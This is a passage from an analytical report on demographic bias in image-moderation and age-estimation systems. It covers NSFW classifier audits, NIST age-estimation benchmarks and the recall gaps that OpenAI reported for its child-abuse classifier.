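The paper's text does not match its table. The text says that children have the highest rate with NSFW-CNN and CLIP-classifier, and that the 15–29 group has the highest with CLIP-distance. In the table, CLIP-classifier flags the 15–29 group most, at 12.31%, followed by adults aged 30 to 64 and then children, while CLIP-distance flags children most. The two CLIP models seem to be swapped in the text.

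The correction matters because the paper presents the result for children as especially concerning. That result rests mainly on CLIP-distance, which flagged 68 of the 745 images of children, or about one in eleven. NSFW-CNN flagged eight, a rate barely higher than its rate for the 15–29 group. CLIP-classifier's high rate for the 15–29 group may largely reflect its gender gap, if many of the people in those pictures are young women. Leu and colleagues did not publish results for age and gender together, so this can't be checked.

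Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies undressed or wearing only a diaper. A cautious platform might want a person to review some of these, but they are also common family photographs. Leu and colleagues could not explain the high rate for children.

### What the heat maps revealed

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture led to a flag. For NSFW-CNN, they used Grad-CAM, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the regions that influenced it most. For the two CLIP models, they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how much the score changes.

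The face was the important region for CLIP-classifier in almost every picture. In one photograph, the map highlighted a woman's face even though a man beside her was showing much more skin. Leu and colleagues concluded that women's faces were a stronger signal to the classifiers than men's bare torsos. NSFW-CNN also responded to some women's faces, as well as to hands and to people eating. The researchers could not tell whether it associated open mouths with sexual content or reacted to close-ups of faces.

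Faces affected CLIP-distance less, which is consistent with its smaller gender gap. But it wrongly flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, while the other two models flagged none of the pictures that showed only food. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of the 17 undisclosed concepts represent objects with similar shapes.

These maps are examples, and the paper does not report how often each pattern occurred. They also come from pictures the models had flagged. Most of the people CLIP-classifier flagged were women, and faces are prominent in many photographs, so its errors would include many women's faces even if the model relied partly on something else, such as hair or clothing. The photograph of the woman and the less-dressed man is better evidence, because both people are in the same setting, but it is only one picture.

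### The same gap in paintings and generated pictures

Tests on works of art can partly check whether women are flagged more only because they wear less in photographs. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. Two of the three wrongly flagged images of women significantly more often than images of men. Clothing is unlikely to explain the gap, since the test used nudes of both genders, but poses and how much of the body is visible could still differ.

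The classifiers disagreed about many of the works, and only 81 images were flagged by all three. A museum posting its collection online could therefore have different paintings removed depending on which model the platform used. False positive rates were highest for art made before the 20th century.

Garcia and colleagues found a possible gender gap in Stable Diffusion's safety checker before Leu and colleagues audited it. Garcia's team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from the caption of each of 4,614 GCC photographs, and recorded which pictures the checker flagged. Captions from photographs of women made up 35.04% of the total but produced 51.61% of the flagged pictures.

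Those percentages are less precise than they sound. The paper reports that the checker flagged 36 pictures, but the published percentages all fit a total of 31, of which 16 came from captions of women's photographs. If gender made no difference, about 11 would be expected, and 16 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Garcia and colleagues also compared four attributes, which gave them several opportunities to find such a difference.

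The gender labels also describe the original photographs rather than the generated images. A caption that mentions only "a person" may come from a photograph of a woman and produce an image of a man, and Garcia and colleagues noticed that neutral captions tended to produce white men. They say they cannot tell whether the generator made more sexual images from captions of photographs of women or the checker was more likely to flag images of women. The later audit makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, since CLIP-distance, a checker of the same design, had only a small gender gap on real photographs.

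### Newer models do not all lean the same way

The classifiers in these studies are several years old. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026), which used the same PHASE-labelled GCC photographs. It compared NSFW classifiers that measure similarity, such as CLIP-distance, with vision-language models that follow written instructions and give reasons for their decisions. Two models were stricter with images of men, and two others removed more images of women. The models also varied widely in how many images they flagged overall.

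These results help interpret the earlier ones because the photographs came from the same collection. If GCC's pictures of women were simply more suggestive than its pictures of men, every reasonable model should flag women more. Two models instead flagged men more, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal and that a large gap like CLIP-classifier's is avoidable. Flagging men more is still unequal treatment, however, and Zawadzka and Głomb found that models that reason before deciding did not consistently reduce bias. They see the written reasons as a gain in transparency. Reviewers may find these helpful, but a plausible explanation from a language model does not prove what caused its decision.

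Developers and independent testers have published little else on how newer models perform by demographic group. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that accepts both images and text in its sexual-content category. The document's performance scores and fairness section cover only text. The fairness section describes how OpenAI reduced bias by training the model on made-up sentences that mention different groups. Developers who use the model to screen photographs can't tell from the document whether it is more likely to block pictures of women.

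A small research team could repeat the audit by Leu and colleagues on FalconsAI's, Freepik's and AdamCodd's detectors, ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard. All five models are available to download, and Panchal and colleagues ran them with their default settings on a single graphics card. The PHASE labels are also public.

### Measuring misses takes explicit images

Even a perfect repeat of that audit would measure only over-blocking, because it included no explicit images. A test that includes them can still fail to measure how often classifiers miss explicit images of some groups. In *Nudity detection in AI* (2018), Terence Eden criticised a comparison of image-moderation services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. DataTurks, which published the comparison, used 90 nude and 90 innocent pictures. Eden downloaded the set and found that every nude picture showed a woman. Only 15 of the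 90 showed women who were not white, while about 31 showed blondes.

The test therefore could not show whether the services detected nude men. For non-white women, each missed picture would lower the measured recall by almost 7 percentage points. Eden also noted that the pictures had no source information and that some looked like stolen selfies. The people in them may never have agreed to be in a test.

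*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports error rates for a detector that other researchers had been using to judge whether image generators still produced nudity. On real photographs chosen because the nudity was easy to see, the detector had a false-detection rate of 0.11% and a missed-detection rate of 21.06%. On generated pictures, the rates were 0.72% and 11.94%. An audit that used only harmless pictures would have rated the detector better on real photographs, even though it missed more nudity there.

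## Tests of age estimation on official photographs

The proxy method for finding child sexual abuse material depends on an age estimator, and a US government agency has tested dozens of age estimators on millions of photographs. The photographs come from visa applications, police records and border checks, which also record when each person was born. Testers can therefore compare every estimate with the person's true age rather than an annotator's opinion of how old they look.

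### Average error, and what it hides

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average number of years between the guessed age and the true age, whether the guess was too high or too low.

Two systems with the same mean absolute error can differ greatly in how often they take a child for an adult. Here are invented guesses from three systems for the same five 16-year-olds:

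| System | Guesses | Mean absolute error | Guessed 18 or over | Guessed 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 14, 14, 14, 15 | 2 years | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| B | 17, 18, 18, 18, 19 | 2 years | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| C | 16, 16, 16, 16, 26 | 2 years | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

System A underestimates age and System B overestimates it, while System C is usually exactly right but occasionally very wrong. Whether B or C is worse for children depends on the cut-off.

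In real systems too, choosing the algorithm with the lower average error can mean choosing the one that more often mistakes teenagers for people aged 25 or older. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested six commercial algorithms for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. On immigration photographs of boys aged 14 to 17, an algorithm from the French company Unissey had an average error of 3.4 years, and one from the US company ROC averaged 4.2 years. But Unissey's algorithm put 10.7% of the boys at 25 or older, compared with 4.1% for ROC's.

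### NIST's results from 2014 to 2026

NIST first tested age estimation in 2014, on about 6 million photographs from visa applications in Mexico. The best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of the images.

The 2024 report by Hanaoka and colleagues reused the visa photographs and added three other sources, for a total of about 11.5 million pictures. The first was police mugshots, and the second was photographs that staff took during interviews at US immigration offices, against a plain background with proper lighting. The third was webcam pictures that officers took at border crossings, often with the head turned or the face underexposed. Developers sent NIST their software, and NIST ran it on photographs that the developers could not see.

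On the visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1, and five of the six algorithms beat the 2014 leader. But no algorithm's guess was closer than the 2014 leader's on more than 61% of the photographs. The new leader, from the US company Incode, guessed 1.5 years too high on average, compared with 0.3 years for the 2014 leader. Overestimating age is the kind of error that causes a proxy system to miss abuse. The averages cover people of all ages, so they do not show how far Incode's algorithm overestimated children's ages.

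NIST kept the test open and now publishes new results every few weeks or months. By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had results for 33 algorithms. This table gives the lowest mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 on each kind of photograph:

| Photographs | May 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Immigration applications | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |
| Visa applications | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
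| Border crossings | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |

The best algorithm varies by row, and one that does well on one kind of photograph may do poorly on another. For example, inbut-000 had an error of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings also depend on which ages matter most, which groups are tested, the image resolution and the cut-off.

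It is unclear how much further age estimation errors can fall. Patrick Grother of NIST told the trade news site Biometric Update that face recognition errors had dropped from 30% to 0.3%, but cautioned that age estimation is a different kind of challenge (*NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark coming soon*). A person's identity is fixed, whereas people of the same age can look years apart.

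Some of the error is also consistent across images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the six algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. All six overestimated his age in nearly every picture, with average errors of 3.8 to 9.7 years. If the same happens with a child who looks old for their age, an age estimator may miss that child repeatedly, and more images of the child would help less than one might expect.

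### Larger errors for women, and differences by region

Age estimators are less accurate for women than for men. Hanaoka and colleagues published errors for six algorithms, three kinds of photograph and three age bands, which makes 54 comparisons between women and men. The error was larger for women in 50 of them, equal in two and smaller in two. On immigration photographs of people aged 18 to 30, for example, an algorithm from the British company Yoti was off by 4.7 years for women and 3.2 for men.

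NIST found the same pattern in 2014 and says the reasons are unknown. Make-up is one possibility, but the evaluation did not measure its effect. The larger average error for women also does not show whether the guesses are too high or too low.

Errors also tend to grow with age, because some adults' faces show ageing much more than others. On immigration photographs of women, the error of Neurotechnology's algorithm rose from 3.8 years at ages 18 to 30 to 9.0 years at ages 51 to 80, while the error of Incode's rose only from 3.3 to 3.5 years. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on younger people because of commercial demand.

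The errors are smaller for children. The most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Teenagers' ages are harder to estimate. In 2024, errors for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 years for Yoti's algorithm to 5.2 years for Neurotechnology's, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*.

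NIST uses region of birth to compare ethnic groups. Its six regions are East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South-East Asia and South Asia. For people aged 14 to 30, Hanaoka's presentation *FATE* (2025) reported errors from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa.

The gaps have narrowed since then but have not closed. In February 2026, a new algorithm from ROC had the lowest error of any submission for West African women (2.9 years), West African men (2.5 years) and South Asian women (2.5 years), Biometric Update reported in *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. These errors were still well above the figure for East European men a year earlier.

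### Challenge 25

Because age estimators make errors of several years, a shop or website that must keep out under-18s usually sets the threshold for the estimate above 18. Under the "Challenge 25" rule, customers whose estimated age is below 25 have to prove their age in some other way, such as with an identity document, and everyone else goes through. The seven-year gap is a buffer against overestimates.

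A false positive under this rule is a minor who passes as old enough. A false negative is an adult whom the software estimates to be under 25 and who then faces a second check. In abuse detection, by contrast, mistaking a child for an adult causes a false negative.

Hanaoka and colleagues published false positive rates for 17-year-olds by sex and region of birth, which gives 12 groups:

| Algorithm (2024 report) | Average of the 12 groups | Boys born in Eastern Europe | Group with the highest rate |
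|---|---|---|---|
| Incode | 4.7% | 0.3% | 11%, girls born in East or West Africa |
| ROC | 10.3% | 0% | 22%, girls born in West Africa |
| Yoti | 11.0% | 0.3% | 24%, girls born in West Africa |
| Dermalog | 13.4% | 4% | 31%, girls born in Eastern Europe |
| Unissey | 19.1% | 4% | 29%, girls born in West Africa |
| Neurotechnology | 35.3% | 6% | 84%, boys born in West Africa |

All six algorithms had their lowest rate for boys born in Eastern Europe, but the group with the highest rate was not the same for all of them. Dermalog's algorithm put 31% of girls born in Eastern Europe at 25 or older, compared with 7% of girls born in West Africa. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The smallest group, boys born in West Africa, had 316 photographs, and Neurotechnology's 84% rate for that group had an uncertainty of about 4 points.

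Girls usually passed as adults more often than boys did. Across all 14- to 17-year-olds in the immigration photographs, Yoti's algorithm put 9.0% of girls and 1.2% of boys at 25 or older. Neurotechnology's algorithm put more boys than girls in that range, 24.8% compared with 17.8%. Hanaoka and colleagues expected the patterns to differ between algorithms because developers train on their own collections, and models are widely thought to do worse on groups that are scarce in the training data. The results fit that explanation but do not confirm it, because NIST did not examine the training data.

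NIST summarises the inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is zero when all groups have the same rate, and it measures differences relative to the average. For 17-year-olds, Incode's algorithm had a lower false positive rate than Unissey's in each of the 12 groups, but a higher coefficient (0.46 compared with 0.20). Choosing Unissey's algorithm for its lower coefficient would therefore have left every group less protected.

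The score that NIST uses to combine the rates for different ages also has a problem. Hanaoka and colleagues call it "ineffectiveness" and meant it to give older teenagers more weight, because they are more likely to try to get past the check. In their example, 60% of 17-year-olds would try, but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. The printed formula instead gives the youngest the most weight, and the published scores seem to contain the same mistake. Incode's score is 1.2%, which is what its rates for ages 14 to 17 produce if 14-year-olds count most. With the intended weights it would be about 3.9%. The other five scores can be reproduced in the same way, and the intended weights would make them about 1.5 to 3.1 times as high.

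### The best rate in 2026

Dermalog, a German company, had the lowest Challenge 25 false positive rate in NIST's May 2026 update, at 0.017 ± 0.010, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The best rate in 2024 was Incode's 0.047 ± 0.017. If NIST calculated both the same way, the best rate fell by nearly two-thirds in two years, and Dermalog's own rate fell to about an eighth of what it had been.

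The ± 0.010 for Dermalog is probably the uncertainty from having a limited number of photographs, not the spread between demographic groups. In 2024, the group rates behind Incode's 0.047 ran from 0.003 to 0.11, far beyond the range that ± 0.017 would suggest. The uncertainties for the 12 separate groups averaged about 0.016, close to the published ± 0.017. Neurotechnology's numbers are consistent with this. Biometric Update reports that demographic disparities are falling among the newest algorithms, but the ± 0.010 does not show how much Dermalog's rate still varies between groups, and one group's rate could be several times the 1.7% average.

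An estimator can have a low false positive rate and still be inaccurate. One that subtracted five years from every estimate would let very few minors through but send many more adults for a second check. In 2024, between 8% and 12% of adults aged 18 to 71 would already have faced that check, depending on the algorithm.

### Why a cut-off of 18 is much harder

Challenge 25 results make age estimators look safer than they would be in the proxy method, which uses a cut-off of 18 with no buffer. If an estimator puts a 16-year-old at 18, the proxy method misses them, but Challenge 25 would stop them.

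In NIST's 2024 report, Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the lowest age cut-off at which each algorithm would pass fewer than 10% of 15-year-olds. It was 19 for Incode's algorithm, 21 for Yoti's and between 24 and 27 for the other four. With a cut-off of 18, all six would have classified at least 10% of 15-year-olds as adults, even in well-lit official portraits. Newer algorithms probably do better, but a 17-year-old is so close to 18 that even a small overestimate can lead to being classified as an adult.

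A company could add a buffer to the proxy method by flagging nude images of anyone who appears to be under 25. That would catch more images of teenagers, but it would also flag many lawful images of adults. The six algorithms estimated that between 54% and 83% of 20-year-olds were under 25, so any of them would flag more than half of the nude images of 20-year-olds. An adult who is wrongly challenged in a shop can show a passport, but the person in a nude image usually has no chance to prove their age, and a human reviewer has only the picture to judge from.

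The gap between groups also depends on the cut-off. The group differences in the Challenge 25 table suggest that a proxy system may miss more abuse images of some groups, but they do not measure that gap, because it takes a much larger error to guess that a minor is 25 or older than to guess that they are 18 or older.

### What official photographs leave out

People in official photographs face the camera with their faces uncovered, while abuse images may be dark or blurred, and some do not show the child's face at all. NIST's border photographs have similar problems in milder form. Incode's algorithm estimated that 3.3% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older in immigration photographs, compared with 17.7% in border photographs. For boys, the rate rose from 0.6% to 6.5%. Unissey's and Neurotechnology's algorithms had lower rates on the border photographs, but Incode's results show that an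 algorithm's advantage on good pictures can disappear on poor ones.

Franc (2023) reached a similar conclusion by comparing published age estimation methods under the same conditions. The differences between methods were negligible compared with the effects of image resolution, how the software aligned the face and how much of the face it could use. Biometric Update reports that in January 2026 NIST began publishing errors by the distance in pixels between the pupils, which will help buyers who expect small or distant faces. These estimators cannot assess images with no visible face.

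Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute phone video of Grother. Even with the camera held still, the estimates shifted by several years as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. A child's expression in an abuse image may be unlike any in a passport-style portrait, and nobody can retake the image.

Region of birth is also a poor substitute for skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues chose countries where birthplace is a fairly reliable sign of ethnicity and excluded countries with high immigration from other continents, such as the United States, Britain and France. The six regions include no country in the Americas, Western Europe or the Middle East. The regional comparison therefore does not cover Black children born in the United States, although a US company's classifier may well have to assess pictures of them.

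NIST chose not to measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that the Fitzpatrick scale does not measure pigmentation accurately and that colours in a photograph depend on the lighting and the camera. They point out that a neural network can use many other features, such as cheekbones, eyelids and jaw shape. These are good reasons to distrust a simple skin-tone label, but without any measure of skin tone, the tests cannot show whether darker skin leads to larger errors among people from the same region, for example because a camera captured less detail.

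The regional comparison also leaves out children under 14, because the immigration photographs it relies on include none. NIST's results for younger children come from the visa photographs taken in Mexico, so the small errors for babies may not hold for babies elsewhere. Hanaoka said in April 2025 that NIST expected a new global collection covering ages 0 to 99 and over later that year. However, NIST's *bynn_000* (2026), a report card for one algorithm updated in July 2026, still describes a main evaluation on the original four collections. The lack of regional data on younger children matters little for the proxy method, whose age errors mainly affect teenagers.

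None of NIST's four collections contains generated faces, and it would be difficult to repeat the test with such faces. A generated child has no date of birth, so there is no true age to measure error against. Testers would have to use the age that annotators perceive, and an estimator that shared the annotators' biases would appear accurate. Testers could instead check whether an estimator gives the same age to generated faces that differ only in skin tone. That would reveal a difference between groups without a true age, though it would not show which of the two estimates was wrong.

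## Tests on confirmed abuse images

Only tests on confirmed abuse images can measure how much abuse a classifier misses, and few organisations can lawfully run them. The main public evidence comes from OpenAI, which announced its abuse classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and published the model card the same day.

### How OpenAI built and tested its classifier

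The US child-protection body NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the training and test data both came from NCMEC's past cases.

A model usually does better on test images from the same source as its training images, so recall could be lower on abuse images from elsewhere or on images unlike those in its training data. OpenAI's card has a section on deduplication, which means removing repeated images so that a model can't score well by recognising training images. But offenders often take many pictures of the same child in the same room, and removing copies doesn't necessarily remove those.

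The classifier's main signal estimates whether an image is CSAM. Another indicates whether the CSAM may be AI-generated, and Newsroom America reports that no other broadly available classifier has a specific signal for this. OpenAI also has internal signals for severe subcategories of abuse.

Rodriguez and colleagues quote results by race only for the main signal. The signal for AI-generated images could have its own gap. If it wrongly marked more photographs of children in one group as AI-generated, investigators might treat those cases as less urgent, even though the classifier had found the images.

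OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on a fixed collection of images, and online, on images that users had uploaded. Only the offline test can measure recall, because the testers know which images in the collection are abusive. The offline test covered photographs and AI-generated images, but ROOST notes that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video.

### Recall for images tagged as Black

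The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported.

| Abuse images tagged as | Recall | Miss rate | Missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 61.3% | 38.7% | 387 |
| The other group with the lowest recall | 84.5% | 15.5% | 155 |
| The group with the highest recall | 90.3% | 9.7% | 97 |

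The classifier's detection rate was 23 to 29 percentage points lower for images tagged as Black than for images of the other groups, and it missed them 2.5 to 4 times as often. Detection rates for the other groups were within six points of one another, so the classifier did much worse for only one group.

The gap could be larger on a platform that uses a higher threshold than OpenAI used in this test. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, as in the earlier invented example, and a platform raises its threshold until recall for the best-protected group falls from 90.3% to 70%. Recall for images tagged as Black would then fall from 61.3% to about 31%, and the gap would grow from 29 points to 39.

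OpenAI evaluated its own product, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the result is unflattering, and a company has little reason to make its classifier look worse than it is. Not everyone who has praised the card is independent of OpenAI. ROOST was a launch partner for the classifier, and Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the article by Rodriguez and colleagues.

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that other developers don't publish model cards, so nobody outside those companies can compare their classifiers with OpenAI's. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's classifier is worse for Black children than competing ones. A platform that switched products because of the 61.3% figure might end up with a classifier that scores lower.

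Rodriguez and colleagues expect other abuse classifiers to have similar biases, because researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering for years. That is a good reason to test the other products, but weak evidence that any particular one is biased. Bias can also take different forms. Leu and colleagues, for instance, found that NSFW classifiers wrongly flagged people with darker skin less often.

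Those fewer false alarms and OpenAI's lower recall could both result from classifiers giving lower scores to every picture of darker-skinned people, as in the invented group C. But the two studies tested different models on different tasks, and skin tone is not the same as race. Checking whether OpenAI's classifier follows this pattern would require its false positive rate for harmless pictures of Black children.

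### What could explain the gap

Some simple arithmetic shows how much each possible cause would have to contribute.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even if the test included few images tagged as Black. A recall of 61.3% requires at least 31 images, because no fraction with a denominator smaller than that of 19/31 rounds to it. If there were only 31, and the classifier's true recall for such images were 84.5%, the same as for the next-lowest group, the probability of it catching 19 or fewer would be less than 1 in 500.

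That calculation assumes the images are unrelated. If the 31 images showed only three or four children, one series of unusually dark or ambiguous pictures could account for most of the misses. The number of different children and cases in each group therefore matters as much as the number of images.

Errors in the race tags are also unlikely to explain the whole gap. The age, race and sex groups are estimates, so some tags are probably wrong, but random errors would usually make the gap look smaller. Errors could create a gap only if they were concentrated among the images that the classifier misses. For example, people or software might tend to tag children in badly lit pictures as Black, and the classifier might also miss more of those pictures.

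Even then, many tags would have to be wrong. Suppose that true recall for Black children is 84.5% and that the classifier missed every image wrongly tagged as Black. About 27% of the images tagged as Black would have to be mistagged to bring the measured recall down to 61.3%, and the share would have to be higher if the classifier caught some of the mistagged images.

Differences between groups in the mix of abuse types could contribute more. Abuse images range from explicit sexual acts to pictures with no explicit nudity, and a classifier will probably find the explicit ones easier to detect. If it caught 95% of the explicit images and 50% of the others, whatever the child's race, its recall would be about 85% for a group in which 77% of the images were explicit and about 61% for a group in which 25% were.

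That is a very large difference in mix, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. So could a difference in the share of AI-generated images, if the classifier detects them better or worse than photographs. Comparing recall between racial groups within each type of abuse, and separately for photographs and generated images, would test these explanations. If the gap disappeared, the classifier would be detecting similar images equally well across racial groups, but Black children would still be less protected if the abuse images of them in circulation had the same mix as the test images.

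Image quality could also contribute to the gap, but blurred or dark pictures would have to be far more common among the images tagged as Black to explain all of it, unless the classifier fails on nearly all poor-quality images. If poor lighting also removes more detail from darker skin, matching images by overall brightness would not fully separate the effects of quality and skin tone.

Weak coverage in the training data seems the most natural explanation, though the published recall figures can't confirm it. The gap is large and affects one group, as one would expect if the model had been trained on few abuse images of Black children. OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, so it can't simply collect more. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform quite differently.

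The results for other groups are a partial check on this explanation. If another group was just as rare in the training data but still had a recall of 84.5% or more, rarity alone could not explain the result for images tagged as Black. Retraining the model with more abuse images of Black children would be a better test.

### The youngest children

OpenAI also found weaker results for images of the youngest children. Age estimators show almost the opposite pattern, doing well on babies and worse on teenagers.

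One possible reason is that nudity is a less useful clue in pictures of babies and toddlers, whom parents often photograph without clothes. A model that has learned not to flag such pictures may also give lower scores to abuse images that resemble them. This would make the youngest children like the invented group B, whose harmless and abusive images overlap more. Lowering the threshold for them would catch more abuse but also flag more family photographs.

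The training data may also contain fewer images of very young children, or the abuse in those images may look different from the abuse of older children. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. More training images would help if the youngest children are rare in the data, but would help less if even an expert needs context to tell an abuse image from a family photograph.

Age could account for part of the racial gap or hide part of it. If the test images tagged as Black included a larger share of the youngest children than the other images did, some of the misses would be due to age. If they included a smaller share, the racial gap among children of the same age would be larger than 23 to 29 points. Separate results for race and age can't show which is true. That requires recall for each combination, such as toddlers tagged as Black, and each combination has fewer images.

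A baby can't tell anyone about abuse, so an image may be the only evidence that it is happening.

### Whether past cases are typical

Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could go undetected more often if the test set reflects real life. There is reason to doubt that any collection of past cases does. ROOST notes that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, and that the hotlines' figures reflect how much abuse people detect and report rather than how much exists.

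A test on confirmed abuse images could underestimate a detection gap between groups, because it leaves out images that nobody found. In an invented example, older tools have found 85% of the abuse images of group A and 60% of those of group B, and the test set contains only these images. In both groups, a new classifier catches 90% of the images the older tools found and 30% of the ones they missed. The test would show a 90% detection rate for both groups, but the classifier would catch 81% of all abuse images of group A and 66% of those of group B.

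| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abuse images that older tools found | 85% | 60% |
| New classifier's recall in the test | 90% | 90% |
| New classifier's recall on all abuse images | 81% | 66% |

The test would show no gap, although the real gap is 15 points. The distortion would be smaller if many of the cases came from police investigations or reports by the public, since these sources can include images that no classifier flagged.

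The bias could instead exaggerate the gap, for example if a few large investigations supplied most of the images tagged as Black and those images happened to be unusually hard to classify. The 61.3% figure is good evidence that the classifier has a serious weakness on NCMEC's material, but its recall on a particular platform could be quite different.

### Why live traffic cannot reveal the gap

From its online test, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while catching about as many abusive ones. This estimate does not show whether the classifier protects all children equally.

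The total can stay the same while protection moves from one group to another. Suppose that users upload 1,000 abuse images of children in a larger group and 100 of children in a smaller group:

| | Found, larger group | Found, smaller group | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 800 of 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 880 |
| New tool | 819 of 1,000 | 61 of 100 | 880 |

Recall for the smaller group has fallen from 80% to 61%, but a company that looked only at the total would see no change.

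Counting the images found in each group wouldn't be enough either. If 5% of them showed Black children, the true share among all abuse images might also be 5%. But if recall were 61.3% for those images and about 87% for the rest, the true share would be around 7%. We can't tell which is right without some way of counting the images missed.

Companies rarely look for abuse images that their classifiers missed. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI explained that its human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged images would reveal some of the misses, but very slowly. If 1 in 10,000 uploads were abusive and the classifier caught 84% of them, a reviewer would have to look at about 62,500 unflagged images to find one miss.

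It is also unclear which product the new classifier improved on. OpenAI was using Thorn's classifier in September 2025, but Newsroom America's report refers only to OpenAI's "existing tool", so the 48% may not be a comparison with Thorn's.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision at a high threshold |
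| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to one kind of penalty |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for drawings and animations |

A ban depends on a company's rules as well as on the image, and several flagged cases could involve the same account, so the result from invideo AI does not mean that three out of four flags were wrong. The companies' percentages cannot be used to rank them because they measure different things.

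SafetyKit's 90% is the most comparable to the recall figures in the model card, because it is a share of the cases the classifier should have caught. But it covers drawings and animations, and a classifier that recognises those well may still miss photographs. None of the three published results is broken down by the race, age or sex of the children.

An ordinary customer could not easily fill this gap, because OpenAI tells developers who use its moderation models never to submit known CSAM. Approved organisations may use the abuse classifier to check images that might be abusive, but that is different from running it on a large set of confirmed images and counting the misses.

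### Earlier tests

Researchers were testing classifiers on real abuse images long before OpenAI published its card, usually in partnership with the police. In *Automatic detection of child pornography using color visual words* (2011), Ulges and Stahl evaluated a detector with police partners and found that abuse images were harder to recognise than adult pornography. In *Leveraging deep neural networks to fight child pornography in the age of social media* (2018), Vitorino, Avila and colleagues trained neural networks on more easily obtained material, then adapted them to real abuse images. Both papers focused on whether detection worked at all, and they report their main results for all images together rather than for separate groups of children.

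*Seeing without Looking* (Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the question of unequal protection. The team studied a collection of just over 2,000 abusive and ordinary images that researchers had built with Brazil's Federal Police. Software measured properties of each image, such as brightness and sharpness, and the team published only combined statistics so that outsiders could learn about the collection without seeing it. The method also includes a check for bias. Similar measurements of OpenAI's test set could show whether the images tagged as Black are darker or more blurred than the rest.

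The UK government paid for a broader evaluation. Its Safety Tech Challenge Fund supported five prototype tools for protecting children on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. REPHRAIN, the UK's national research centre on privacy, harm reduction and adversarial influence online, evaluated all five. To its knowledge, this was the first independent public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online.

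REPHRAIN's criteria included performance, fairness, security, transparency and the effect on human rights. For each criterion, the evaluators described which protective measures a tool had and which it lacked. This kind of assessment can show that a developer has not checked for bias, but it does not measure recall, so a tool with every recommended measure could still miss more abuse of one group than of another.

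Safe Online, which funds child-protection work, summarised the research after speaking to Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol. The researchers concluded that existing CSAM detection tools often do worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds. They said a key cause was a lack of ethnic, gender and age diversity in the training data.

This finding agrees with OpenAI's results for images tagged as Black and suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. But Safe Online's summary gives no error rates and refers to existing tools in general rather than to the five prototypes. The researchers also reported a shortage of diverse benchmark datasets, which makes it hard to measure how much worse a tool does for a particular group. So their finding is better evidence that unequal detection is common than of how large the gaps are.

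The researchers also argued that a tool should be evaluated for its intended use, because one that works well in one setting may be unfit for another. Police sorting a seized hard drive can accept many false alarms to miss fewer abuse images. A messaging service that checks millions of private pictures would probably need a much stricter threshold, which could widen the detection gap.

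## Studies of image generators and their filters

Researchers who cannot lawfully work with abuse images can still make thousands of other pictures with an image generator and run an NSFW classifier on them. Studies that do this tend to find that the classifier flags more pictures of women than of men. Either the generator makes more sexual pictures of women, or the classifier flags more non-sexual pictures of women.

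### Why counting flags is not enough

If s is the share of a group's generated images that really are sexual, then:

flag rate = s × recall + (1 − s) × false positive rate

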